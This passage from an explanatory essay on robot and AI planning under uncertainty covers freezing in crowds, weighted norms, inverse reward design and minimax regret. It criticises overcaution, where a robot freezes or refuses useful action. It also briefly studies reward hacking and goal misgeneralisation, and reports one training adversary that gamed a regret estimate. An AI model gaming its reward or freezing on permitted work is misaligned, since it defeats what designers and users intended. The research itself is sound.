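These experiments differ from the hospital case. The robot on the tracks faced no uncertainty about its situation or the effects of each choice, and its choice between four lives and one was far starker than whether to speak up about a beep. Blame also reflects people's judgments, which could be wrong. Still, a company that programs its robots to stop when in doubt shouldn't assume that the public will see stopping as neutral.

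### The freezing robot problem

A physical version of this paralysis occurs in robotics. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how a robot crossing a busy room can stop or make pointless evasive manoeuvres because its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, even though a person could have walked through.

A typical planner of this kind predicts where each person will walk over the next few seconds. It gives every path the robot might take a cost, made up of the path's length and penalties for collisions, and averages that cost over the predictions:

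J(r) = ∫ c(r, x) p(x | z) dx

Here r is the robot's path, x is everyone else's paths, and z is what the robot has observed so far. The robot starts along the path with the lowest J, and the planner recalculates when new observations arrive.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that uncertainty is not the main reason a robot runs out of acceptable paths, so better predictions wouldn't solve the problem. Uncertainty does contribute, because the area where each person might be grows as the planner looks further ahead, and before long these areas cover the whole floor. But suppose the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk. It then has no need to average and evaluates each path by c(r, x), with x known. Every extra person still takes up more of a fixed floor, so the robot's best remaining path can only get worse, and in a dense enough crowd there is no gap at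 all. Even in a sparse crowd, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder will send the robot on a long detour, though they would have been willing to let it pass.

The mistake is to assume that people will walk where they would have walked if the robot weren't there. In fact they make room for one another. Trautman's planner therefore predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together:

p(r, x | z) ∝ ψ(r, x) · p(r | z) · ∏ p(xᵢ | z)

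The last two terms are the separate predictions for the robot and for each person. The term ψ makes a joint future less likely if any two of these agents come too close. For one pair at distance d at one moment, it contributes the factor 1 − α·exp(−d²/2s²), where s sets the safety distance and α the strength of the effect. With α at 0.99, a future in which two people occupy the same spot becomes a hundred times less likely, while one in which they stay well apart is almost unaffected. The planner finds the most probable joint future, and the robot takes the first step of its path in that future. Often, a couple of people shift slightly in that future and the robot goes between them.

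The planner doesn't depend on people always cooperating. Trautman considered a model in which everyone gives way to the robot, but rejected it because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Under the joint model, if someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the observations eventually outweigh the expectation that the person will step aside, and the robot goes around.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. They completed 488 runs, and in each the robot had to cross six metres of floor. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the team counted the run as unsafe.

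| How the planner predicted people | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperating, each with one known destination | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperating, each with several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

The planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe largely because it was too cautious around people. To stay away from them, it kept sending the robot along the walls, and the robot didn't move precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls.

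A simpler planner came closer to the strictest-norm rule. It drove the robot straight towards its goal at the highest speed it calculated to be safe, and stopped if no speed was safe. It had no unsafe runs, but once the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre, the robot stopped and waited for people to leave. Trautman and colleagues deliberately made this planner as basic as they could, so its failure doesn't show what a sophisticated cautious planner could manage. They also noticed that people can't tell whether a completely stopped robot has broken down or is waiting for them. The cooperative robot, by contrast, kept turning on the spot to look for an opening, and one diner responded by dancing in front of it.

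The results are limited because the operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd. Even the cooperative planners failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder.

Robots still freeze in crowds sixteen years after Trautman and Krause's paper. *TASC* (2026) gives the same explanation as that paper, that a planner which doesn't model people making room comes to judge every forward path unsafe. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach and has the robot follow a group of pedestrians who are going its way. One part of the system picks a point for the robot to follow, and another steers safely towards it. On one real and one synthetic crowd dataset, this robot froze less than those it was compared with, and was safer and more efficient.

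It is hard to know how much progress such results represent. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities, or tests at densities beyond those the developers worked with. Some simulators also leave out people stepping aside for the robot, which helped in the cafeteria. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a simulator in which people avoid each other but don't react to the robot, which stops a planner from doing well by barging through. Its crowd of 20 people on 144 square metres has a density of about 0.14 people per square metre, well below that of the cafeteria at its busiest.

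A better model of how people behave improved the crowd planner without making it more tolerant of collisions with them. A similar approach may work for norms. If the robot starts to speak in a ward, a nurse will probably hush it, and the harm will be slight. A planner that accounted for this might treat the ward's ban on speaking as less of an obstacle. But this works only where people can correct a mistake in time, and a patient in trouble may not be able to.

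### Weighing one violation against another

When every option breaks some norm, the main solution is to choose the least serious violation. Kasenberg and Scheutz built a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that does this. In the simplest test, the robot's only norm was to keep all the rooms clean at all times, which was impossible because a person kept making messes and the robot had to recharge. A planner that only maximises the chance of obeying every norm cannot rank cleaning above standing still in this case, because that chance is zero whatever the robot does.

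Kasenberg and Scheutz give each norm a weight. At every time step, the robot either keeps or suspends each norm, and suspending one costs its weight. Later costs count for slightly less, by a factor γ per step, which they set at 0.99:

total cost = Σ γᵗ · (weights of the norms suspended at step t)

The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected total, so it suspends as few important norms as it can, for as short a time as it can. In the first test, it stopped cleaning now and then to recharge, since a flat battery would have ended its cleaning permanently.

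The more interesting tests involve broken glass on the floor. The robot has up to four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep the rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

Vacuuming up the glass damages the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. If the robot leaves the glass, there is a 0.125 chance at each step that the person will walk in and get hurt. Ignoring the glass for one step therefore carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up.

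In another test, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. It takes one step to reach them, and there is an 80% chance that they will still be talking, so the interruption has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot then leaves the glass where it is, which suspends the cleaning norm at every step from then on and adds a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call. Under the strictest-norm rule, it would have had no permitted plan, because it must remove the glass but can't do so without damaging itself.

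The usual objection is that somebody has to set the weights. The robot's choice can depend heavily on them, as in the phone call example. If the cleaning norm had a weight of 2 instead of 1, the penalty for warning the person and leaving the glass would be 203.96, and the robot would damage itself to avoid a permanently untidy floor. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would have the same effect, because the penalty for leaving the glass would then be 1,000. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the method needs the weights in advance and that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

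Surveys of normative demand could help set the weights. Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on how to order terms like "frowned upon" and "forbidden". From that order, a designer could conclude that injuring someone is worse than interrupting them, but not whether it is ten times worse or, as these weights imply, eight thousand times worse. Deciding that requires the trade-off that the strictest-norm rule was meant to avoid.

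The objection is much weaker when one side of a conflict far outweighs the other. In the first broken-glass test, the weight on injuring people could fall from 40,000 to about 1,600 and the robot would still vacuum rather than ignore the glass for a single step. Rough weights are good enough for cases like this, but they become a problem in close cases, where reasonable people would disagree about the right answer anyway.

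How designers divide up the norms matters as much as the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot either keeps a norm or suspends it, so a slight breach counts as much as a gross one. Suppose the hospital robot has narrowed its situation down to the isolation room or the patient alarm, with a weight of 20 on the isolation room's norm and 30 on the alarm's. Speaking carries a penalty of 20, leaving carries 30, and showing text carries 50 because it breaks both norms. The robot therefore speaks, and it ranks showing text, which maximin would choose, last.

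Suppose the designer splits each norm in two. During an alarm, the robot must alert someone by any means (25) and must do it aloud (5). In an isolation room, it must not speak (18) and must not stay (2). The penalty is still 20 for speaking and 30 for leaving, but it falls to 7 for showing text, so the robot shows text.

This calculation also treats both contexts as certain. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the robot can see what state it is in, which an AI unsure of its context can't do. The natural fix is to multiply each weight by the probability that its norm applies. With the undivided norms, the robot would then speak only if the alarm was at least two-thirds as likely as the isolation room. That brings the method close to maximising expected value. If there is time and somebody is nearby, the robot could also ask.

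The method is also slow, because every norm adds a choice between keeping and suspending it. Four norms give 16 combinations at each step, and twenty give more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest finding ways to pick out the few norms likely to be relevant, but the robot would then again have the problem of recognising its context.

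## How does risk-averse planning with inverse reward design handle the same doubt?

Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot could weigh one violation against another because its designers had given it suitable weights. Designers often get such weights wrong, or leave some out because they didn't foresee a situation. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the weights as evidence of what its designer wanted. The robot uses inverse reward design (IRD) to infer a range of goals the designer might have had in mind, then chooses a plan that still does well under the least favorable of them. This planning is risk-averse because it counts bad possible outcomes more heavily than a simple average would.

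In the running example from "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer named Alice builds a robot that drives to a target across dirt paths and lawns. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores each route so the robot can look for the best one. Hers favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass, and it works well on the grounds where she tests it. Then the robot goes somewhere with lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her formula has no sensible score for it, and the robot may drive straight in.

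### From one written reward to many possible ones

The reward Alice wrote is the proxy reward, and the one she would have written with unlimited foresight is the true reward. Both have the same simple form. Each route has a list of feature counts, φ, such as the number of steps on dirt, grass and lava, and the reward multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

reward of a route = w · φ(route)

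The central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. It makes no claim about how the proxy will do anywhere else. Write φ̄ for the average feature counts the robot collects in training when it follows the proxy. The probability that w holds the true weights, given the proxy, is then

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̄) / Z(w)

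P(w) is the prior, the robot's belief about the weights before it saw the proxy. β measures how good a designer Alice is. If β is zero, her proxy carries no information, while a high β means she nearly always picks a proxy that works well in training. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, so the formula compares her choice with the alternatives.

Suppose the training ground has two routes to the target. The long way round is eight steps of dirt, and the shortcut is two steps of dirt and three of grass. Alice could have written a proxy that sends the robot either way, and she wrote the one that sends it round. With β at 1, three candidate rewards compare like this:

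| Candidate true reward | Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Long way round | Shortcut | Chance that Alice writes her proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is bad, lava is harmless | −1, −3, 0 | −8 | −11 | 0.95 |
| Grass is bad, lava is terrible | −1, −3, −100 | −8 | −11 | 0.95 |
| Grass is as good as dirt | −1, −1, 0 | −8 | −5 | 0.05 |

Alice's choice is about twenty times as likely if she dislikes grass, so the robot becomes fairly sure about grass. But the top two rows are the same because no training route touches lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and drops out of the formula. After seeing the proxy, the robot is exactly as unsure about lava as it was before. This holds even if Alice's formula contains a lava weight, because that weight never affected anything she could observe.

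People interpret each other's instructions in a similar way. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Hadfield-Menell said that you interpret a goal someone gives you by thinking about the settings they expected you to be in.

Z(w) is hard to compute because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, they used a random sample of proxies. In the second, they acted as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her proxy produces, and inferred her goal from these demonstrations using inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that works from behaviour alone.

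### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The robot now draws a set of possible true rewards from this distribution and applies maximin to them. It can do this for a whole route, ξ, or separately for each square, s, along the way:

whole route: choose ξ to maximise min over w of [w · φ(ξ)]

each step: choose ξ to maximise Σ min over w of [w · φ(s)], summed over the squares s on the route

Suppose a route crosses one square of moss and one of gravel, neither of which appeared in training. One sampled reward gives moss −10 and gravel +10, and another gives the reverse. A planner that takes the worst case over the whole route scores it 0, because the total is 0 under both rewards. A planner that takes the worst case at each step counts both squares as −10, for a total of −20. If a detour scores −3, the first planner will cross and the second will go round.

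The per-step planner is more cautious because it picks the worst sampled reward separately for each square, so it guards against a combination of penalties that no single sampled reward contains. The norm-by-norm version of the strictest-norm rule has the same effect.

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planning methods, taking the worst case at each step was more cautious than taking it over the whole route, and substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of rewards. The whole-route planner needs one sampled reward that is pessimistic about every dangerous terrain at once, while the per-step planner needs only one pessimistic sample for each terrain, which is much easier to get. If they're right, some of the benefit comes from compensating for rough inference and would shrink as the inference improved.

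If the robot instead averaged over the sampled rewards, it would plan as if the average reward were certain, discarding the uncertainty it had just worked out. Hadfield-Menell told the AXRP podcast that, as far as the robot can tell, lava could just as easily be a magic carpet that carries it to the target. If the prior treats good and bad surprises alike, they cancel out and the robot may drive across the lava.

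Hadfield-Menell defended risk aversion as a way to build in the knowledge that surprises can be catastrophic without specifying how likely each catastrophe is. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that making extreme outcomes more probable wouldn't be enough if the good extremes became more probable too. Hadfield-Menell agreed that the prior would have to give more weight to the bad extremes, and thought it might be easier to change the planner's objective. On this view, risk aversion is a substitute for beliefs that nobody has managed to specify, and a robot that had those beliefs could avoid lava by maximising expected value.

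### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of squares on which a robot moves up, down, left or right to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. There were four conditions, two in which the robot had ready-made terrain indicators and two in which the terrain type was hidden behind raw sensor readings:

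| Condition | What the proxy scores | How lava can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | Training never tested the lava weight |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 sensor readings per square | A formula fitted to the three safe terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
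| Classifier | The output of a classifier for the three safe terrains | The classifier may label lava as the target |

The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square and compared it with the share for a robot that took the proxy literally.

The paper presents its results as bar charts without printed values, so only the pattern is clear. With ready-made indicators, the IRD robot avoided lava reliably in both the side-effects and the reward-hacking conditions. It did about as well with raw observations, although nobody had given it a way to label lava. The classifier condition was much harder for both robots. The literal robot did worse because each map had several lava squares, and the classifier only had to mistake one of them for the target. The IRD robot did worse because it had to work out simultaneously which weights on the raw readings would reproduce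 the classifier's behaviour and how unsure to be about them.

The measure favours caution, since a robot that never moved would score perfectly. The maps also favour caution, because the only unfamiliar terrain in them was deadly and avoiding it was always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that outside such maps the robot would also avoid unfamiliar good things, like a giant pot of gold. A hospital robot with the same planner might avoid a volunteer who offers to carry its message to the patient, if it had never encountered a volunteer.

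No human designer took part, either. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the two indicator conditions and set the scores themselves in the other two. One of the paper's three referees for NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that published it, wanted to see the method on a realistic task with a reward that a person had written. Another asked where the prior over true rewards should come from, which matters most for features like lava, because the robot has no other information about them.

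### Worst compared with what?

Applying maximin to inferred rewards has a less obvious problem, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in an appendix. The robot can learn from Alice's choices only how she compares one route with another. If her true reward gave every route an extra 100 points, she would write the same proxy, so the inference can't detect them. The extra points raise every route's average equally, so they don't affect a planner that averages over rewards. But maximin will treat a reward that happens to have a low constant as the worst case whatever the robot does. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" for this reason, and that it took him a long time to find out why.

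The solution is to choose a baseline, which is an outcome that every sampled reward scores as zero, and to measure everything else against it. But the choice of baseline can determine what the robot does. Take the hospital robot's three rooms as three sampled rewards, L, W and E, each a guess about what the designer wanted. To measure against showing text, subtract its payoff (6, 4 and −2) from the others under each reward. Leaving, which was worth 0 throughout, then scores −6, −4 and 2, with a worst case of −6. The worst cases for all three baselines are:

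| Baseline | Speak aloud | Show text | Leave | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | −20 | −2 | 0 | leave |
| Showing text | −24 | 0 | −6 | show text |
| Speaking aloud | 0 | −4 | −10 | speak aloud |

The robot always picks the baseline action, which scores zero under every sampled reward. Another action can beat it only by scoring above zero under all of them, and here none does. An instruction to plan for the worst case therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the baseline for comparing outcomes.

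This also affects the patient alarm. Under maximin, the robot showed text there because the table scored all four settings on one fixed scale, with leaving during an alarm at −30. Suppose instead that the four settings were sampled rewards and the baseline was leaving. Under the alarm reward, leaving would then score 0, showing text 25 and speaking 40. The worst cases would be −20 for speaking, −2 for text and 0 for leaving, so the robot would leave during the alarm. A hospital could prevent this by rating the harms in every room on a common scale, but the robot can't infer such a scale from a designer's choices.

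Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines. The simplest, the robot's starting position, makes the robot stay where it is, or try to, when it is very unsure. The hospital robot would then stop just inside the door, which is no safer a default here than under the strictest-norm rule.

Another baseline is the average behaviour from training, which makes the robot fall back on what it did there. This worked best in Lavaland. *Inverse Reward Design* attributes that success to the similarity between the training and test maps, where the robot could usually find a route much like the ones it knew, and suggests that the right choice of baseline will depend on the situation. In the hospital, for example, if the designers had tested the robot only in lounges, where it always spoke, this baseline would amount to speaking, and the robot would talk aloud in what might be a recovery ward.

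The remaining option compares a route with all the routes available under the same reward. The baseline is the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over every route, which is always a little above the reward of the best one. In the hospital example, it is about 10.0 under L, 4.0 under W and 0.1 under E. Subtracting it from each action's reward gives worst cases of roughly −24 for speaking, −4 for text and −10 for leaving, so the robot shows the text. This method comes close to minimax regret, which measures every action against the best one in the same context.

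Filan worried that a system that guesses what its designer meant would be harder to predict than one that does what it is told. Hadfield-Menell answered that the designer provides the predictability by choosing the baseline. If a robot should act differently when it doesn't know what to do, someone has to specify how, because the robot can't work that out from what it doesn't know. The designer must make the same decision for the strictest-norm rule when it permits no action. With maximin, the designer has to make this decision in advance, though they may do so unintentionally.

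### How the two kinds of caution differ

Both methods guard against the worst candidate they consider, however unlikely it is. The strictest-norm rule selects candidates using a plausibility threshold, ε, whereas the IRD planner considers whichever rewards it happens to draw. A reward with a 2% probability has an 18% chance of turning up in ten draws and an 87% chance in a hundred. The number of samples therefore largely determines whether unlikely rewards are considered, much as ε does in the strictest-norm rule. With few samples, two identical robots could behave differently in the same room because they drew different rewards.

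The number of samples also affects how bad the worst candidate looks. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the team used a bell-shaped prior over rewards out of laziness. If the prior for an unfamiliar terrain is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the worst of ten draws will be about −1.5 on average, and the worst of a thousand about −3.2. Drawing more samples would therefore make the robot more cautious even though it had learned nothing new about the terrain.

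The IRD planner compares amounts of reward, whereas the strictest-norm rule only checks whether actions are permitted. If the worst sampled reward for an unfamiliar square is −3 and each extra step reduces the reward by 0.1, the robot will take a detour of up to 30 extra steps to avoid the square, but will cross it if the detour is longer. Under a prohibition, the robot would stay off the square however long the detour was, and might have no permitted route at all. The IRD robot can still end up useless if its baseline is to do nothing and no other plan looks better under every sampled reward.

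The bigger difference is that a robot under the strictest-norm rule can only consider contexts that somebody has listed, while a robot using IRD detects unfamiliar ones by comparing what it perceives with what it encountered in training. If its designers never tested it near an isolation sign, the IRD robot will be unsure what they want there, even if they never thought of isolation rooms.

This doubt is about what people want, but the hospital robot's problem is mainly that it doesn't know where it is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly separates empirical uncertainty about how the world works from "specification uncertainty", a designer's doubt about which formal description captures what they have in mind. In its model, all uncertainty about the reward is specification uncertainty. If the hospital's designers had trained their robot in lounges, wards and isolation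 rooms, IRD would leave it with little doubt about what they wanted in each, but wouldn't help it tell a ward from a lounge. To cover both doubts, a planner could sample pairs of a possible room and a possible reward, and apply maximin to those pairs.

Norms are also awkward to express as weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that IRD can't be expected to work well unless one of the rewards it considers is reasonably close to the true one, and they considered only rewards that are weighted sums of separate features. With one weight for speaking and one for an alarm, no such reward can make speaking bad in general but good during an alarm. The designer would have to add a separate feature for speaking during an alarm, and most hospital norms have exceptions like this.

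### Later tests and criticisms

Researchers who extended IRD have often kept the inference but dropped the worst-case planning. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the robot query its designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate proxy for each of several training environments, and combines them into one distribution over true rewards. The robot then maximises expected reward, and the paper mentions risk-averse planning only as an alternative. If lava appears in any of the environments, the designer has a reason to give it a sensible weight, so a wider range of training environments reduces the need for caution, though not about things that appear in none of them.

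*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) keeps the risk-averse planning and adds questions about batches of new environments, some with features the robot hasn't met before. The robot moves on a 12-by-12 grid and plans with either the worst sampled reward for each square or the average reward minus a penalty for variance. Liampas reports that the method learned more efficiently and accurately than the earlier version that asked questions, and that it adapted quickly to new features. He also lists "blindness to success" as a drawback of such simple planners, which is the pot-of-gold problem. The variance penalty may make it worse, because a square whose reward could be either ordinary or very high has a high variance even though nothing bad can happen there.

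A more realistic test came from Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*. Their robot was a ground vehicle in a detailed simulation of a village. It learned from a person's driving instead of from a written proxy, so they consider a direct comparison with IRD difficult. The person kept almost entirely to asphalt, in an area with no mud. The researchers then sent the robot on three journeys where mud was present, five times each, and compared it with a standard learner that ignored its own uncertainty:

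| Journey | Time in mud, standard learner | Time in mud, cautious learner | Path length, standard learner | Path length, cautious learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 327 | 336 |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 267 | 436 |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 465 | 455 |

The drawback of caution is clearest on the second journey, where the robot took a 63% longer path to avoid the mud. On the third, it avoided the mud and took a slightly shorter path.

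Worst-case reasoning probably did not produce these results, though. Ellis and colleagues' method gives a terrain the lowest possible weight only if its uncertainty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.99. Mud scored 0.981, so the robot used mud's average weight of −0.687, which was probably negative mainly because the possible weights ran from −2 to 1. The standard learner left mud at its starting value of zero, so the cautious robot's advantage seems to have come from a pessimistic prior. With a slightly lower cut-off of 0.95, both mud and grass would have received −2, and the robot would have treated the grass beside the road as no better than terrain it had never seen.

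*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more philosophical criticism of inverse reinforcement learning and related methods. A robot that is unsure which reward function describes a person's wishes still assumes that some reward function does, and it cannot represent doubt about that assumption. This criticism also applies to IRD, and the alarm example is a small case of it. The paper also objects that rewards inferred in existing environments may stop applying once the AI changes its surroundings. That is less of a problem for a robot using IRD, which becomes unsure when it meets features that training didn't cover. It would still be a problem if the AI changed what familiar features meant, for instance if patients came to rely on the robot's voice as a sign that all was well.

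IRD also can't make a robot cautious about something it doesn't perceive. On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell described related experiments in which a simulated robot learned from a person's instructions. Irrelevant extra features did little harm, because the robot eventually ruled them out. When the researchers hid features that mattered to the person, the robot could become confidently wrong, and sometimes disobeyed them in the first round. A hospital robot whose camera can't read an isolation sign would likewise have no reason to be cautious near one.

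*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that uncertainty is a good guide to danger, and gives less weight to rewards about which both the model and its human raters are unsure. If that means shrinking an uncertain reward towards zero, then zero is the baseline, and an uncertain penalty for lava would shrink too.

*UBP2* (2026) gives a reason to question risk-averse planning. Its robots learn a reward from people's preferences between behaviours, and during training they explore by seeking out uncertain options. In a side experiment, the researchers made the planner penalise uncertain plans after training. Across four simulated tasks, success fell from 86.2% to 51.0%, from 89.5% to 85.9%, from 36.4% to 6.4% and from 77.7% to 30.8%. The estimates are noisy, and the second drop is well within the margin of error. The researchers speculate that the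 uncertainty showed where there was something to learn and was not a reliable sign of risk. The experiment measured only task success, so it can't show whether the cautious planner avoided any harm. The Lavaland experiment measured only harm, so it can't show how much task performance was lost in avoiding it.

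## Do minimax regret and expected value avoid excess caution?

If the isolation room is still plausible, the strictest-norm rule and maximin both make the hospital robot leave, because neither counts an undelivered message as a loss. Minimax regret does. The regret of an action is the gap between what it yields and what the best action would have yielded in the same context. The rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. With u(a, c) for the payoff of action a in context c:

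regret(a, c) = (the largest u(b, c), over every available action b) − u(a, c)

choose a to minimise (the largest regret(a, c), over every c in K)

The rule goes back to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, although Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that he suggested it without endorsing it. The regrets in the hospital are:

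| | Lounge (L) | Ward (W) | Isolation room (E) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak aloud | 0 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| Show text | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Leave | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the robot shows the text. Maximin favored leaving because showing the text might do 2 units of harm in an isolation room. Minimax regret weighs that harm against the 10 units the robot gives up if it leaves a lounge. Whichever room the robot is in, no other action would have done more than 4 units better than showing the text.

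Minimax regret also doesn't require choosing a baseline. Adding 100 to every payoff in one room leaves the regrets unchanged, because the best action there gains as much as the others. Under maximin, the baseline determined whether the robot left during a possible patient alarm. Under minimax regret, with the alarm added as a fourth context, the largest regrets are 24 for speaking, 15 for text and 40 for leaving, so the robot shows text whatever the baseline. The rooms still need a common scale, though. If the payoffs in the isolation room were six times as large, text would have a regret of 12 there and the robot would leave.

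Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give another reason to prefer regret. They consider infrastructure planners who must decide how much to build without knowing, for example, how many homes will switch to hydrogen heating. Suppose one scenario goes badly whatever the planners do, and the options hardly differ in it. A rule that minimises the worst cost will base the whole decision on that scenario and may give up large gains in the others. Minimising the worst regret gives that scenario little influence, because no option in it is much worse than the best.

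They also ran a simple numerical test with two equally likely scenarios, three options and random costs between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.3429, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.3286. A planner who used the probabilities would get the lowest possible average, which works out at 0.325. Minimax regret therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between the worst-case rule and that minimum, without using the probabilities.

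### How minimax regret performs in planning

Regan and Boutilier compared maximin with minimax regret for a planner that doesn't know exactly what its user wants. The planner starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state, and tightens these bounds by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reward is at least 5. After each answer, it makes a new plan.

On 20 random problems with ten states and five actions each, the minimax-regret plans came much closer to the truly optimal plan than the maximin plans did. When the questions were about the rewards most important to the current plan, minimax regret needed, on average, fewer than 50 questions to find a near-optimal plan and fewer than 100 to find a provably optimal one. Except at the very start, it also beat maximin on worst-case value, which is what maximin is designed to maximise.

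That last result is possible because the rules led to different questions. Those chosen under minimax regret were more useful, so part of its advantage came from better information. In a second test, which allocated computing resources between two servers, the questions covered only 12% of the 900 possible rewards under minimax regret, compared with 68% under maximin. The hospital robot could also ask fewer questions under minimax regret. The rule picks text whether speaking in a ward is worth −20 or −200, so the robot doesn't need to know which.

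Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, tested the rule where the uncertainty is about the world. In one simulation, which is close to the hospital robot's situation, an underwater glider has to cross part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6am and 6pm, using a plan made in advance. The currents change every hour, so there are twelve possible sets of currents, and the glider will face only one of them. The other simulations involved choosing treatments for patients who respond differently, and crossing a disaster area with swamps and obstacles in uncertain places.

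Rigter and colleagues measured each plan's largest regret across the candidate worlds. Their planner generally did significantly better than planning for the worst case or for an average of the candidates. An exact method for a simpler class of plans also did well, but it couldn't solve the medical problems within the ten-minute limit. The methods' average scores across 250 medical problems ranged from 0.50 to 0.91, where 1 is the worst result any method produced. Because the planner was minimising the largest regret, its success on that measure doesn't show that its plans were better on average.

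The planner did better still when it assumed that the same candidate world would last for several steps, instead of letting the worst case change at every step. A glider that prepares for the 7am current in one square and the 5pm current in the next is guarding against currents that can't occur together, much as the per-step planner did in Lavaland. Rigter later withdrew the paper's claim that the method is exact when the uncertainties at different steps are independent (*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, which all had dependent uncertainties.

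### Training an AI with minimax regret

Developers can also use minimax regret during training, so that the AI doesn't learn to ignore rare contexts. A robot trained almost entirely in lounges might learn to speak every message aloud, when its designers wanted it to deliver messages without disturbing anyone. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

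*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse's goal is to reach the cheese, but in most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner does nearly as well as one that looks for the cheese.

Standard training draws mazes from a fixed mix and maximises the average score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a corner-seeking mouse can count as near-optimal if mazes with the cheese outside the corner are rarer than the training's margin of error. Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. For a corner-seeking mouse, those are mazes with the cheese outside the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing them until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.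 The researchers also proved that a mouse within a small margin of the minimax-regret optimum is within the same margin of the best possible score for any mix of mazes.

The results in practice were weaker than those proved. In two of three grid worlds, standard training produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of training levels were revealing. In the third, it needed about 1%. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were revealing. The best of these methods, which had exact regrets, still worked in all three worlds when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

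Without exact regrets, the same adversary did worse than standard training in the most complex world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. It estimated the best possible score on a level as the best score the mouse had ever achieved there. The mouse seldom did well by chance on the revealing levels, so their estimated regret was low and the adversary neglected them.

The main weakness is still that regret is hard to estimate. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) say in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and they propose one that works better in their tests. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a system that estimated regret as the gap between two agents' scores. Its adversary apparently learned to tell the agents apart and widened the gap by making the task easier for one and harder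 for the other.

The main proof assumes that the mouse can see which maze it is in, but the hospital robot can't tell which room it is in. Even with better estimates and perfect training, the robot would still have some regret.

### The problem of irrelevant options

The standard objection to minimax regret is that an action the robot would never choose can change what it does. Suppose engineers give the hospital robot a button that summons the infection-control team. Pressing it is worth 12 in an isolation room but −30 in a lounge or a ward, where it causes a costly false alarm. The best payoff in the isolation room is now 12, so every other action has more regret there:

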